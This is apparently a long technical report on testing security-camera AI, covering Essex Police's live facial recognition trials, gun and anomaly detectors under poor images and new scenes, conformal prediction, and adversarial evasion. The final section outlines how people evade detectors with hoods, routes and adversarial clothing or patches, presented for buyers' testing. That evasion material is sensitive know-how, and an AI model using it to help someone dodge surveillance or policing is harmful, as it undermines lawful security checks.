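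The laboratory tested the same video of a walk with and without the volunteer's picture on the list. A live trial can't repeat a walk exactly, so to measure both misses and false alerts, testers can put a random half of the volunteers on the list and swap the halves the next day.

Testers should write down which measures they will use before the first walk. Suppose volunteers make 100 walks, the system detects 60, and 20 of the missed walks passed outside the zone where the software can compare faces. The detection rate is 60% of all walks, or 75% of the walks inside the zone. The force can use the first rate to estimate how many wanted people the system will miss on that street, and the supplier can use the second to judge how well the software handles the faces it gets. A force that chooses between the two rates after seeing the results will be tempted to publish the higher one. The plan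 should also name the result that would stop the purchase. The Chelmsford result would clearly have failed the 85% minimum in the shopping-street example.

The number of volunteers needed depends on how precise the estimate must be. To measure a detection rate near 89% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 150 people who each walk once. If the rate is near 50%, the tester needs about 385.

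A trial should run on more than one day, because detection rates can vary between days. On Oxford Street, the laboratory measured 84% detection on 7 July 2022 and 91% a week later, although the second day was busier, with about 4,400 people an hour compared with 3,400. The trial should cover the hours, seasons and crowds in which the force plans to work, with enough volunteers in each condition to show a difference between them. Using the same volunteers in daylight and at dusk makes the comparison fairer, because some faces are harder to match than others.

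Testers stage events to test gun detection and behaviour analysis. They can leave a bag on a platform, lie down in a ticket hall or climb over a barrier, and note the time and the camera. Each type of event needs its own detection rate, since software that detects someone crossing a line may be useless at detecting a fight. Actors fight and fall differently from people in real trouble, so success with staged events is weaker evidence than success with seeded faces. Nobody can safely stage a crush or a fire in a busy station, so buyers have to rely on recordings of those. Testers should use a replica gun only in an empty building and tell the police beforehand, because an alert could bring armed officers.

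### What Essex Police knew before the Cambridge trial

Corsight had given the force results from a US Department of Homeland Security test in September 2022, in which its algorithm correctly identified 99.8% of people, according to Jennings. The test was meant to be realistic, with heavy traffic and cameras of varying quality, but it gave little indication of how well the algorithm would work from a van in an Essex high street.

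The force ran its own acceptance test on 23 and 24 July 2024, using police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds. Jennings reports that there were no false alerts at a threshold of 45 and that the force took this to show the software was safe to use. He does not give a detection rate. The force then chose a threshold of 55 for its deployments to make false alerts even less likely.

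In Southend on 19 October 2024, cameras scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people and raised five alerts, one of which led officers to the wrong person. While investigating that error, staff found an early warning that the system might also be missing people. They reran the day's video with the same watchlist at several thresholds, and at 40, four more people set off alerts. These people looked like people on the watchlist, though the comparison was not conclusive, and Jennings took this to mean that the system had missed them at the threshold of 55.

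If all four were wanted, the live system had found at most half of the wanted people, four out of at least eight. But some of the four may not have been wanted. At the laboratory's false alert rate for a threshold of 40, scaled to 1,322 images, that many faces would produce about eight false alerts (the author's calculation). Essex has had far fewer false alerts than the laboratory's rates predict, so the actual number was probably lower. By the time of the re-run, officers could no longer stop the four people to check who they were.

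Rerunning old video at a lower threshold takes little effort, and a force should do it regularly. It can't replace seeded targets, because it still misses wanted people who score below even the lower threshold or whose faces the camera never captured.

### The Cambridge trial

Researchers sent 188 actors past cameras on marked police vans during a real deployment, Liberty Investigates reports. Essex Police published the results in March 2026 in Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey's *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*. False alerts were extremely rare. The system was more likely to detect men than women, and Black people than people of other ethnicities. The researchers concluded that the force could safely lower its threshold.

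| | Cambridge trial | National Physical Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date of the walks | Chelmsford, February 2025 | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| People | 188 actors | 401 volunteers |
| How the software ran | Live, during a deployment | On saved video |
| Detection rate at 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black and white people detected | About 10 more Black people in every 100 | 90.8% and 87.6% |
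| People who set off false alerts | Six, four of them Black | Three at threshold 55, two of them Black |

### Which explanations for the gap have support

The published figures rule out several explanations for the gap of almost 39 percentage points. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because even if each of the 188 actors counts as a single trial, the Cambridge figure is uncertain by only about seven points either way (author's calculation). Both tests used the same threshold, so a difference in settings there can't explain it. The mix of people can't account for it either, because even white men, the group the software detected least often in the laboratory's test, had a detection rate of 86%. The length of the watchlist hardly affects detection, so it can't explain the gap.

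Conditions at the site probably explain part of the difference. Essex Police say the surroundings affected detection in both studies, and the laboratory's results varied by nine points across five sunny days. Nobody has shown that light, weather and crowding together could account for a difference of almost 39 points.

Other explanations are guesses. Actors in February may have worn hats, hoods and scarves. According to Jennings, the Cambridge researchers set out to study covered faces, but only to see whether face coverings accounted for differences between groups. Some actors may have walked outside the zone where the software compares faces. The software may also have dropped frames from live video that it would have processed from a recording.

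The cameras may also have caused some of the misses, since the laboratory's video did not come from the Essex vans. After the force stopped its deployments in August 2025, Corsight made it easier to manage settings for groups of cameras, for example when adding a wide lens. The force also raised the minimum size at which the software will compare a live face, from 50 pixels to 60. These changes show that the force wanted better control of its cameras, but not that the old settings caused the misses. The larger minimum could cause new misses, because people must now come closer to the camera before the software tries to match them.

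Liberty Investigates also mentions the possibility that developers had overtrained the algorithm on Black faces. No published experiment supports this, and it would explain the difference between groups but not why the system missed half of everyone.

Testers could answer much of the question by running saved video from Chelmsford through the same software offline. If detection rose to nearly 89%, the fault would lie in live processing. If it stayed near 51%, they could watch the missed walks and sort them by whether the face was covered, small or blurred, or the person was outside the zone. But Essex Police normally delete their camera footage within 31 days, so a force has to arrange to keep trial footage before the trial starts.

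### How far the two studies disagree about bias

The two studies' results on bias are closer than Essex Police suggest. The force presents them as disagreeing because the difference in detection between ethnic groups was statistically significant in the Cambridge trial in Chelmsford but not in the laboratory's test. In the laboratory's test at threshold 55, the software detected about 9.9 walks by Black volunteers for each one it missed, which is 1.4 times the figure of about 7.1 for white volunteers. If the software found 57 of every 100 Black people and 47 of every 100 white people in Chelmsford, which would fit the ten-point difference that Jennings reports, the same ratio would be 1.5.

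So the software may be equally biased towards detecting Black people on the watchlist in both settings, and the gap in percentage points may look bigger in Chelmsford because the system performed worse on everyone there. The National Physical Laboratory also found a significant ethnic difference in detection at threshold 40, in the same direction. A test on clear pictures can therefore understate how much a bias will matter on the street.

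The false alerts are harder to interpret. Black people made up a quarter of the Cambridge sample but four of the six people wrongly identified. The report, as quoted by Liberty Investigates, called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If everyone were equally likely to set off a false alert, the chance of at least four of the six being Black would be about 3.8%. One more wrongly identified person from another group would have raised that to 7% (both figures are the author's calculations). Six people are weak evidence on their own, but Black volunteers also had the most false alerts in the laboratory's test.

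Jennings nevertheless says the Cambridge findings show no disparity in incorrect identification at threshold 55. Both statements could be true if most of the six errors occurred at lower thresholds. Those errors would still matter to a force considering lowering its threshold, as the Cambridge researchers had suggested it could.

### The pause and the return to use

Essex Police stopped using live face matching on 26 August 2025. Essex Police later said they had done so after receiving the Cambridge study, while they waited for the laboratory's. Jennings gives that reason too, but also says the force paused after three false alerts in nine days:

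| Date in August 2025 | Watchlist picture | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | A 1.9-kilobyte file | The system should have rejected the picture |
| 23 | A 9-kilobyte file of "reasonable quality" | The match scored 55.19, just above the threshold |
| 26 | A 216-kilobyte file showing a missing child from the side | The match scored 75.46 |

The force blamed all three on poor pictures, which fits the first case. In the second, the person stopped looked like the person on the list, and the score was just above the threshold, where one would expect an occasional false alert. The third is the most worrying because no stranger scored above 61 in the laboratory's test, so raising the threshold by a few points would not have prevented this alert. Jennings says that the child and the person stopped looked very similar. The side view may also have contributed, but nobody has published a test of that.

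The false alert on 18 August also shows why a force must test its repairs. After the mistake in Southend, which the force traced to a thumbnail picture, Corsight changed the software to block poor images. Jennings expected this to prevent a repeat, but ten months later the system accepted a 1.9-kilobyte file. The force's new 100-pixel minimum for watchlist faces should keep out tiny pictures but would still allow a large one taken from the side. A tester could check this in an afternoon by trying to upload a set of unsuitable pictures.

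The force took the conflicting studies to a committee that advises public services in Essex on the ethics of using data. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that in November the committee advised the force not to ignore either study, and to bring the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. The committee also wanted regular testing, suited mainly to the people of Essex. This was good advice. The force had told the committee that copying other forces' trials might not be suitable because counties have different populations, and the same objection applies to video from London and Cardiff.

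Essex Police say they adopted the committee's recommendations and favoured neither report. In their public account, they do not explain the gap in detection. They say both studies "show that the algorithm used performs at a high level", but do not mention that one found the system missed about half of its targets. The force kept the threshold at 55 after taking scientific advice from Paul Taylor.

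Corsight meanwhile changed the algorithm to reduce the difference between groups. *Police force stops using facial recognition tech* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the force believes the update has corrected the problem. The laboratory's test dates from May 2025, and the change followed the Cambridge report, so probably neither study covers the software now in use. The force's accounts of its decision mention no new trial with seeded targets. The obvious way to check the update would have been to repeat the Chelmsford trial with the new software, which would also have shown whether detection had improved.

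### What operating logs cannot reveal

Essex Police resumed using facial recognition on the streets in April 2026. By the end of July they had carried out 22 deployments, scanned 353,000 faces and made 57 arrests, according to a company announcement that Biometric Update reported. The system raised 173 alerts, and the force recorded none as false.

If all 173 were correct and the laboratory's detection rate applies, about 194 wanted people walked past and the system missed 21 of them. If the Cambridge rate applies instead, about 341 walked past and it missed 168, but the log would be the same. The author calculated these figures, counting each pass as a separate person.

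Before the pause, the force had one correct alert for every 7,400 faces, and since April it has had one for every 2,000. The updated software may be finding more of the people on the list. The force may have chosen places where more wanted people go, or put different people on its lists. The new minimum size for live faces could also contribute if the system no longer counts smaller faces. The force would need to test with seeded targets to find out whether better software caused the increase in correct alerts, because the increase alone doesn't show that.

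The same problem arises from one day to the next. Across 16 deployments listed by Essex Police, with watchlists of about 1,900 to 2,600 people, the alert rate ranged from one per 740 faces to one per 7,400. When the rate was low, there may have been few wanted people in town, or the light may have been bad.

The reported absence of false alerts is also not fully certain, because officers intervened after only 143 of the 173 alerts. The force had to judge the other 30 matches without an intervention to confirm them. Under Essex Police policy, an alert is a "confirmed true alert" only after officers have engaged with the person. If all 30 were wrong, the false alert rate would be about 1 in 12,000, still well within the national guideline. If none were wrong, the force can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 118,000. Such a record would be more useful if it counted confirmed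 and unconfirmed alerts separately.

Published logs can also contain mistakes. The force's website lists four false alerts from "more than 108,000 faces" over 76 deployments, while Jennings lists nearly 2.6 million faces for the same number of deployments. The larger total is more believable, since a single deployment in Southend accounted for 39,401 faces. The website also equates a false alert rate below 0.2% with fewer than one false alert per 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The two figures seem to come from different watchlist sizes in the laboratory's results.

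The logs also can't show whether the system still detects some groups more often than others. Essex Police now review their alerts, interventions and outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity, but say they don't normally record the demographic make-up of their watchlists. If a quarter of the alerts concern Black people, the force can't tell whether that matches Black people's share of the watchlist. Even if it could, it still wouldn't know the demographic make-up of the people who walked past. The force's review of earlier deployments found no disparity in outcomes, but it could not have found the kind of disparity that the Cambridge researchers measured.

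The evidence from London has the same gap. The Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces in a pilot in Croydon, where officers monitored the cameras remotely, and reported one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released its full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the claim. A complete evaluation would need to include how many known people the police sent past the cameras and how many of them the system missed.

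### Testing on the public

One objection to seeded trials during live deployments is that they scan the faces of thousands of people who never volunteered. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* criticises police trials for weak protections and oversight. Karen Yeung, a law professor and co-author of the underlying study, warns that live face matching is powerful, intrusive and easy to expand, and has great potential for misuse. She is concerned about people's privacy and their freedom to speak, gather and go about their lawful business.

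In an earlier series of trials, the Metropolitan Police tested facial recognition while also using it to make stops. University of Essex academics observed six deployments in London for the report *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2*. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that only eight of 42 matches were correct and that people were wrongly stopped. The academics urged the force to stop testing, and the force attacked their findings, although it had commissioned the report. The headline figure of 81% is the share of matches that were wrong, so it doesn't measure how many wanted people the cameras missed.

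The police have a reasonable case for testing in live operations. The Chelmsford trial was designed to reproduce a real deployment, and nothing in the American tests or the laboratory's video had suggested that detection could be so low. People in a real crowd block the view of faces and move unpredictably, which a few actors in an empty car park would not reproduce. Jennings adds that until very recently there was no nationally approved test of live face matching, so each force had to find its own evidence.

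That case supports testing among real crowds, but the police don't have to stop anyone based on an unproven system. For the trial, a force can use a watchlist containing only the volunteers and a set of filler pictures, and tell officers not to act on alerts. Passers-by would still have their faces scanned, so the force would need a lawful basis, clear signs and a short period for keeping the video. The police would forgo a few days of possible arrests, but they would learn the system's detection rate before relying on it for arrests. Essex Police had been making arrests with the system for months before anyone measured how many wanted people it missed.

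## Testing under poor images, new scenes and look-alike objects

Nobody knows why Corsight's software found only half of its targets in Chelmsford, partly because the light, the crowd and the cameras all differed from those in the recordings. With recorded material, a tester can change one condition at a time and measure its effect on performance, and can also try conditions that rarely come up in a short site trial, such as a gun at the far end of a dark corridor.

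### Why image models fail on unfamiliar pictures

Training adjusts a model until its scores separate the training examples. The model can use any feature that separates them, including the background, the camera angle and the way people usually hold a gun. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it works on the training pictures but has nothing to do with the target.

A model trained on collections of gun pictures can learn many shortcuts. According to *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020), most public handgun datasets show the weapon in profile, filling the frame, against a plain background. A ceiling camera records a gun as a few dark pixels, half hidden by a hand. A model trained on the dataset pictures can do well on similar pictures and still be useless on footage from that camera.

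The harmless pictures matter just as much. In *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) trained an image model on about 10,400 gun pictures and as many pictures without guns, picked at random from general collections such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of subjects such as frogs and lorries. A model could distinguish many of these from the gun pictures by detecting a hand, and would then flag anyone holding up a phone. Nobody has shown that this model did so, but a test on pictures from the same collections would not reveal it.

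Training corrects a model's scores only on the training pictures, so a picture unlike any of them can get a high score or a low one. A model whose only labels are "gun" and "no gun" must give one of them to a picture of a spider on the lens.

### Making the picture worse in steps

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the standard method in a 2019 benchmark, which added noise, blur, simulated weather and other damage to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. To test a security camera system this way, a tester takes recordings whose contents are known and makes copies with several levels of blur, darkness and compression. Shrinking the picture imitates distance, because a gun that spans 48 pixels at five metres spans 16 at 15 metres. The tester then runs the system on every copy, at the threshold it will use in service.

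If *d*₀ is the detection rate on the original recordings and *d*ᵍ the rate at grade *g*, the share of performance lost is:

loss at grade *g* = (*d*₀ − *d*ᵍ) / *d*₀

The figures below are invented, for a gun detector tested on 200 clips with a visible gun.

| Darkness | Guns found | Detection rate | Share lost | Share of school hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 184 | 92% | 0% | 80% |
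| Grade 1 | 178 | 89% | 3% | 10% |
| Grade 2 | 150 | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Grade 3 | 70 | 35% | 62% | 3% |

The detector meets the 90% minimum from the school example on the original clips. Weighting the results by how often each grade occurs at the school lowers its detection rate to 88.8%, below the minimum. A school that opens for evening basketball would have to give the dark grades more weight. The tester should also count false alerts at each grade, because darkness can hide a harmless object or make it look like a gun.

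Corral-Sanz (2024), in *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, tested YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on versions of 892 test pictures with random black and white specks, blur, darkness, shrinking or part of the scene covered. The detector had been trained on 4,132 pictures of handguns and long guns without these distortions. The specks reduced detection by far the most.

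That ranking depends on the grades chosen, because no common scale compares an amount of blur with an amount of specks. The five kinds of damage also did not include compression, which affects nearly all security video. A buyer should first look at poor footage from the site, then choose types and grades of damage to match it. Real footage also combines kinds of damage. For example, a distant gun in a dark corridor is small, dim and often blurred, and the combined loss may be larger than the separate tests suggest.

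A system that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that a robustness claim must name the system, the condition and the performance the system will maintain. A tester can check the claim that a system "finds at least 85% of visible handguns that span 16 pixels at darkness grade 2", but "works in poor light" is too vague to test.

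### Guns in footage from new places

Artificially degrading an image doesn't change the scene it shows. To find out whether a model depends on familiar scenes, testers keep all images from some places out of the training data, then test the model on those images.

In *CCTV-Gun*, Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) tested five gun detectors on camera images from three sources. Two sources showed staged attacks, and the third came from videos of real robberies and shootings. They first trained the detectors on each source and tested them on other images from it, then trained them on two sources and tested them on the third. They scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of guns a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, across all confidence thresholds.

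| Test images | Average gun size | Trained on the same source | Trained on the other two sources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staged scenes, 41 backgrounds | 25 pixels | 86.8 to 91.7 | 47.8 to 61.2 |
| Staged attack, three cameras | 47 pixels | 36.5 to 48.9 | 15.9 to 27.3 |
| Real robberies and shootings | 16 pixels | 43.4 to 57.4 | 3.7 to 11.7 |

Detectors trained only on staged scenes were close to useless on real crimes, and their ranking changed. The detector that did best when trained and tested on real footage fell from 57.4 to 6.8, a loss of 88%, when trained on staged scenes instead. The second-weakest fell from 48.4 to 11.7, which was now the highest score. A buyer who chose the detector that scored best on familiar footage would have chosen the wrong one for a new site.

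The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The same-source test used 185 of the real images, and the other test used all 1,616. Those images came from 74 videos at two frames a second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If frames from one robbery were in both the training and the test images, the same-source scores are too high. Testers should therefore divide recordings between training and test sets by camera or building, never by frame. The real footage was also only 320 by 240 pixels, well below the resolution of a modern school camera.

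Das and colleagues later tested gun detection on whole video clips. Four versions of their model classified every staged clip correctly, so the staged test was too easy to show which was better. When trained and tested on real crime clips, the same four scored 76%, 84%, 86% and 92%.

Even the best version's 92% accuracy appears to come from a test of only 50 clips. The published percentages fit a result in which it missed one of 26 guns and flagged three of 24 harmless clips (the author's reconstruction). That is one false alert for every eight harmless clips, and with so small a sample, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 98%.

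Most published scores come from familiar images. *AI-Based Weapon Detection for Security Surveillance*, a review of 101 papers from 2016 to 2025, found reported precision between 78% and 99.5% but limited validation in the real world. For example, *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports 94.3% precision and a 90.2% detection rate on a separate portion of its own weapon images, and calls this "good generalization". About 80% of those test images contained a weapon, which is true of no school corridor. If each of them showed one weapon, the detector made about 95 false detections in 2,191 images. At that rate, a camera examining ten frames a second would produce one about every two seconds, before the extra checks that the system applies across several frames. (These are the author's estimates.)

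### Harmless objects that look like guns

A test needs harmless objects that are easily mistaken for guns, as well as guns that are hard to detect. An early detector in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues, 2025) mistook an infrared thermometer and a mobile phone for guns. Only 50 of the 9,500 images the team eventually collected are listed as harmless. Yellapragada and colleagues set aside 29 staged images that contained objects similar to handguns. All five detectors did worse on this small sample, scoring 67.8 to 73.8, compared with 86.8 to 91.7 on the full test from that source.

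Some ready-made test collections include look-alike objects. *Weapons detection for security and video surveillance*, from the SCI2S research group in Granada, offers one that pairs weapons with objects people hold in a similar way. Deepknowledge-US's *DISARM dataset* includes real camera video and a staged room with both guns and look-alikes. Its developers report a detection method that cut false positives by 70%, but a buyer would also need to know how many real guns that method missed.

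A school can add its own objects to the test, such as umbrellas, cordless drills and the drama club's props. Testers should film each one in someone's hand, from several angles and distances, and report the false alert rate for each.

Look-alikes can include shadows as well as objects people carry. In *Why AI fails with image classification and computer vision*, David Riedman, who runs a database of American school shootings, describes a case at Brazoswood High School in Texas. The school went into lockdown after software reported a gun, but the software had mistaken a shadow on a drainage ditch, lined up with a person walking past, for the weapon. From a camera a few metres to one side, the shadow and the person would probably have appeared separate.

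| Test | Would it have included the shadow? |
|---|---|
| Gun pictures with added blur or darkness | No, because the ditch is not in them |
| Phones, umbrellas and other hand-held objects | No, because the mistaken shape was on the ground |
| Footage from other schools | Only if one had a similar ditch at a similar angle |
| Ordinary footage from this camera, with people walking past the ditch | Yes, if the light was right |

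Suppose the shadow is dark enough for one hour on sunny days, and one walk in 50 brings a person into line with it. Testers who filmed 150 independent walks during that hour would have a 95% chance of catching the problem. Filming the same number on a cloudy day would miss it. Testers could work faster by checking each camera's picture at different times of day, marking any dark, narrow shapes and sending volunteers past them. The school could then move the camera, or set the software to ignore that part of the picture, though it would then miss a gun there.

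### Unusual behaviour in new scenes

Behaviour analysis depends even more on the scene, because many systems learn what is normal from ordinary footage and flag whatever differs. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen abnormal frame higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built simple detectors from four general image models and four collections of campus and walkway video. Each detector compared a frame with the five most similar normal frames from its training video and treated a large difference as abnormal. The average AUC was 70.4% when the training and test video came from the same collection and 49.9% when they came from different ones. A second way of measuring the difference gave almost the same drop. One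 detector scored 90% on the walkway where it was trained and 35% on a busier campus. A score below 50% means that normal frames from the new place tended to differ more from the training video than the real anomalies did.

With the threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal frames, Rashidi's detectors flagged about 73% of normal frames in familiar scenes and 90% in new ones (the author's conversion). The detectors were deliberately simple. They looked at single frames and could not detect movement, so the result doesn't show that every product fails this badly. Rashidi also reports about 32,000 false alarms an hour, but this is less useful than the share of frames because it counts every flagged frame at ten frames a second, and a real product would merge a run of frames into one alert.

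More elaborate models have had mixed results. The method in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), which trains on examples of abnormal video, beat every method it was compared with on unfamiliar collections, but its AUC was only about 56%. Models that discard the background and reduce each person to a moving stick figure, such as those in *STEP* (2026) and *VQ-VAD* (2026), do better.

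| Source | What the model uses | Training and test video | AUC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Rashidi | Single frames | Same collection | 70% |
| Rashidi | Single frames | Different collections | 50% |
| *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* | Video, including abnormal examples | ShanghaiTech, then UCF-Crime | 56% |
| *STEP* | Body movements | ShanghaiTech, then UBnormal | 82% |
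| *STEP* | Body movements | UBnormal, then ShanghaiTech | 77% |
| *VQ-VAD* | Body movements | CMU Panoptic, then ShanghaiTech | 75% |
| *VQ-VAD* | Body movements | CMU Panoptic, then HuVAD | 57% |

The last two rows come from one model tested in two new places, so a test in a single new place can mislead. Testers should hold out several places and report the worst result as well as the average.

Even 82% may be too low for practical use. If the scores of normal and abnormal frames followed bell curves of equal width, a system that caught 90% of the abnormal frames would also flag nearly half of the normal ones (author's calculation). Stick figures also leave out abandoned bags, smoke and weapons, so a buyer who needs alerts for those needs another method.

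### Models that answer questions about video

Models that read both images and text can answer typed questions about a camera's video, such as whether anyone is climbing a fence. *SurveillanceVQA-589K* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of these models on a large set of questions about surveillance video. The models did especially badly on questions about causes and abnormal events, the questions a security team would most want answered.

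Some of the reference answers may be wrong, because an AI model helped write the questions and answers from human descriptions. The eight models date from May 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but a buyer can't assume that they do, because models that are better at reading pictures in general may not be better at reading dim, distant camera footage.

A buyer can test such a product with pairs of clips that differ only in whether the event happens. The share of "yes" answers on clips with the event is the detection rate, and the share on clips without it is the false alert rate. Testers should also vary the wording, because a question that presupposes a weapon, such as "What weapon is the man holding?", may draw a different answer from "Is the man holding anything?" If the product answers only yes or no, the buyer can't reduce false alerts by adjusting a threshold.

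### Wider training data

The most direct remedy is to train on images like those the system will process. In the CCTV-Gun experiment, training on real crime footage raised average precision on that footage from at most 11.7 to at least 43.4, although the scores before and after came from different test images.

*Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that public datasets contain few scenes of public places in India and concentrate on guns and knives. It adds 336 frames selected from phone videos of iron, wooden and plastic rods, but these come from only 15 scenes, so a model could learn the scenes instead of the rods. Generated video can supply events that are rare or dangerous to film, and *Pistachio* (2025) reports that models trained on its generated videos also work well on some real datasets. A buyer should still ask for results on real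 footage from places not used in training, since generated video may have its own visual quirks.

Training on more data can also make a detector worse. Yellapragada and colleagues took detectors pretrained on general photographs and trained them on real crime footage, either directly or after extra training on staged gun scenes. The extra step lowered the score for four of the five detectors, in one case from 57.4 to 47.5, and left the fifth unchanged. This may be because guns in the staged scenes were larger and clearer.

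Training can work better when the objects in the training images are about as small as those that cameras record. *Effective Strategies for Enhancing Real-Time Weapons Detection in Industry*, the paper behind the DISARM dataset, does this for weapons with a method called Scale Match. The developers report a gain of 13 points in average precision on small objects. If a school gives a supplier footage for training, it should keep the footage from some cameras for the test. Otherwise a good result may show only that the model works in the corridors it was trained on.

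### Detecting unfamiliar input

A second remedy is a check that measures how much each picture differs from the training pictures and flags those that differ too much. It should flag pictures from a covered lens or a camera knocked out of position. The developer uses ordinary footage to set the limit, for example so that the check flags 1% of it.

Rashidi's detectors are a check of this kind, and their results show its main weakness. In a new place, the background alone made harmless frames look distant from the training video, and the measure no longer separated normal from abnormal frames. A supplier that installs the check without adjusting it to each camera may get warnings about everything. The check might also have made the opposite error and passed the Brazoswood picture as familiar, because the grass, person and dark shape in it may all have been common in the training pictures.

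The check should be judged by how many of the system's errors it catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector makes 100 errors on 10,000 clips, and the check flags 600 clips, including 70 of the errors. Staff would review 530 clips that the system had handled correctly, and 30 errors would still get through. The buyer must also decide what happens to a flagged clip. If the software discards it, a blocked camera could miss events without anyone knowing, so somebody has to receive the warning.

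### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method from the 1990s, turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a stated confidence. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who may have one of four diseases. A conventional model might output "B", while a conformal predictor might output "B or D" at 95% confidence. For a gun detector, the possible sets are "gun", "no gun", both, or occasionally neither.

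The method needs a calibration set, which consists of examples with known answers that the developer did not use in training. For each one, the developer calculates how well the true answer fits the model's scores. The predictor then includes every answer that fits a new picture at least as well as a cut-off taken from the calibration set. With confidence 1 − *α*, the guarantee is:

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

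This holds for any model, but a bad one will often give "gun or no gun", which is no use to the school. A higher confidence level also makes the sets larger, and at 100% they contain every possible answer.

For rare targets, the basic guarantee is nearly worthless, because a predictor that always outputs "no gun" is almost always right. The developer must therefore calibrate on guns separately. Suppose testers stage 99 independent walks with a gun and rank the system's scores. If the system raises an alert for any score at or above the fifth-lowest, the next gun has at least a 95% chance of triggering an alert. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the system misses the gun only if that score is among the lowest five. The guarantee does not cover false alerts, which the tester has to count on harmless footage at the same threshold.

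The argument requires the new gun and the calibration guns to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this. Suppose the testers filmed all 99 walks in daylight, the fifth-lowest score was 0.62, and every gun scores 0.20 lower at dusk. A gun then needs a daylight score of at least 0.82 to set off an alert at dusk. If 44 of the 99 fell short of that, the detection rate at dusk would be about 56%, although the system would still carry a 95% guarantee. (These figures are invented.)

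Calibration examples that are too alike, such as 99 frames from one walk, cause a similar failure. The 95% is also an average, so a detector could reach it by finding nearly every rifle even if it finds far fewer pistols.

Bellotti and Zhao recommend checking that the stated confidence holds in practice. For a school, that means staging more walks with a replica gun in the empty building, at dusk and on the cameras with the worst views, and counting how many set off an alert. If far fewer than 95% do, the school needs to recalibrate with walks from those conditions and then count the false alerts at the new threshold.

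## Testing against people who try to evade the cameras

Staged walks at dusk show how well a detector works in poor light, but an intruder who knows about the cameras can look for the darkest entrance, pull up a hood, and try something else another night if that fails. Tests under typical conditions can therefore make a system look much safer than it is against someone who chooses the conditions.

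### Average loss and worst-case loss

Count a miss as a loss of 1 and a correct alert as a loss of 0. If *x* is a walk past the camera and *δ* is one of the changes open to the opponent, such as putting up a hood, then:

average loss = mean over *x* and *δ* of loss(*x*, *δ*)

worst-case loss = mean over *x* of [maximum over *δ* of loss(*x*, *δ*)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that volunteers walk 100 routes past a face matching system in four different ways.

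| Way of walking | Routes on which the system missed the volunteer |
|---|---:|
| Bareheaded | 10 |
| With a hood | 30 |
| Under an umbrella | 25 |
| Behind a taller friend | 35 |
| At least one of the four | 60 |

The average loss is 25%. Someone who always walks behind a taller friend gets past the cameras 35% of the time, and someone who knows which trick works on each route gets past them 60% of the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on testing defences for image models, suggests scoring each picture by the attack that works best on it, which gives the worst-case loss of 60%. The 35% figure is more realistic for a wanted man who has to choose his trick before he leaves home.

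The gap can be large for real models too. In *AUTO-ART*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Talluri (2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading models on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, though the size of the gap may differ for security cameras. Even 60% is a lower limit on the true worst case, because a fifth way of walking might have worked on some of the other 40 routes.

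### Choosing the opponent

Testers have to decide what the opponent knows and can physically change, how many attempts the opponent gets, and what counts as success. The three opponents below are examples.

| Opponent | Knows | Can change | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted man who spots a police van | Where the camera is | His route, his hood and where he looks | One |
| Thief who keeps returning to a shop | Which visits ended with a guard | Clothes, entrance and time of day | Several |
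| Intruder with technical help | The detector, from a copy of it | A pattern printed on clothing | Thousands on a computer, one at the site |

In a white-box test, the tester has full knowledge of the model. But the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) needs only the detector's scores, so a buyer should ask who can see those scores and who can get a copy of the software.

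A disguise can count as successful if the detector misses the person in most frames, or only if it misses them in every frame. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) measures both. Suppose a disguise makes the detector miss the person in 75% of frames, and the person is in view for 30 frames. If one detection is enough for an alert, the system will almost certainly raise one. If the software requires five detections in a row to reduce false alerts, the chance of an alert is only about 2%. This calculation treats frames as independent. Neighbouring frames are alike, so the real difference between the two rules would be smaller, but testers should still use the alert rule that the site will use.

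An opponent may also want to cause false alerts so that staff stop responding, for example by using a printed picture that the detector wrongly identifies as a real target.

### Simple ways to avoid detection

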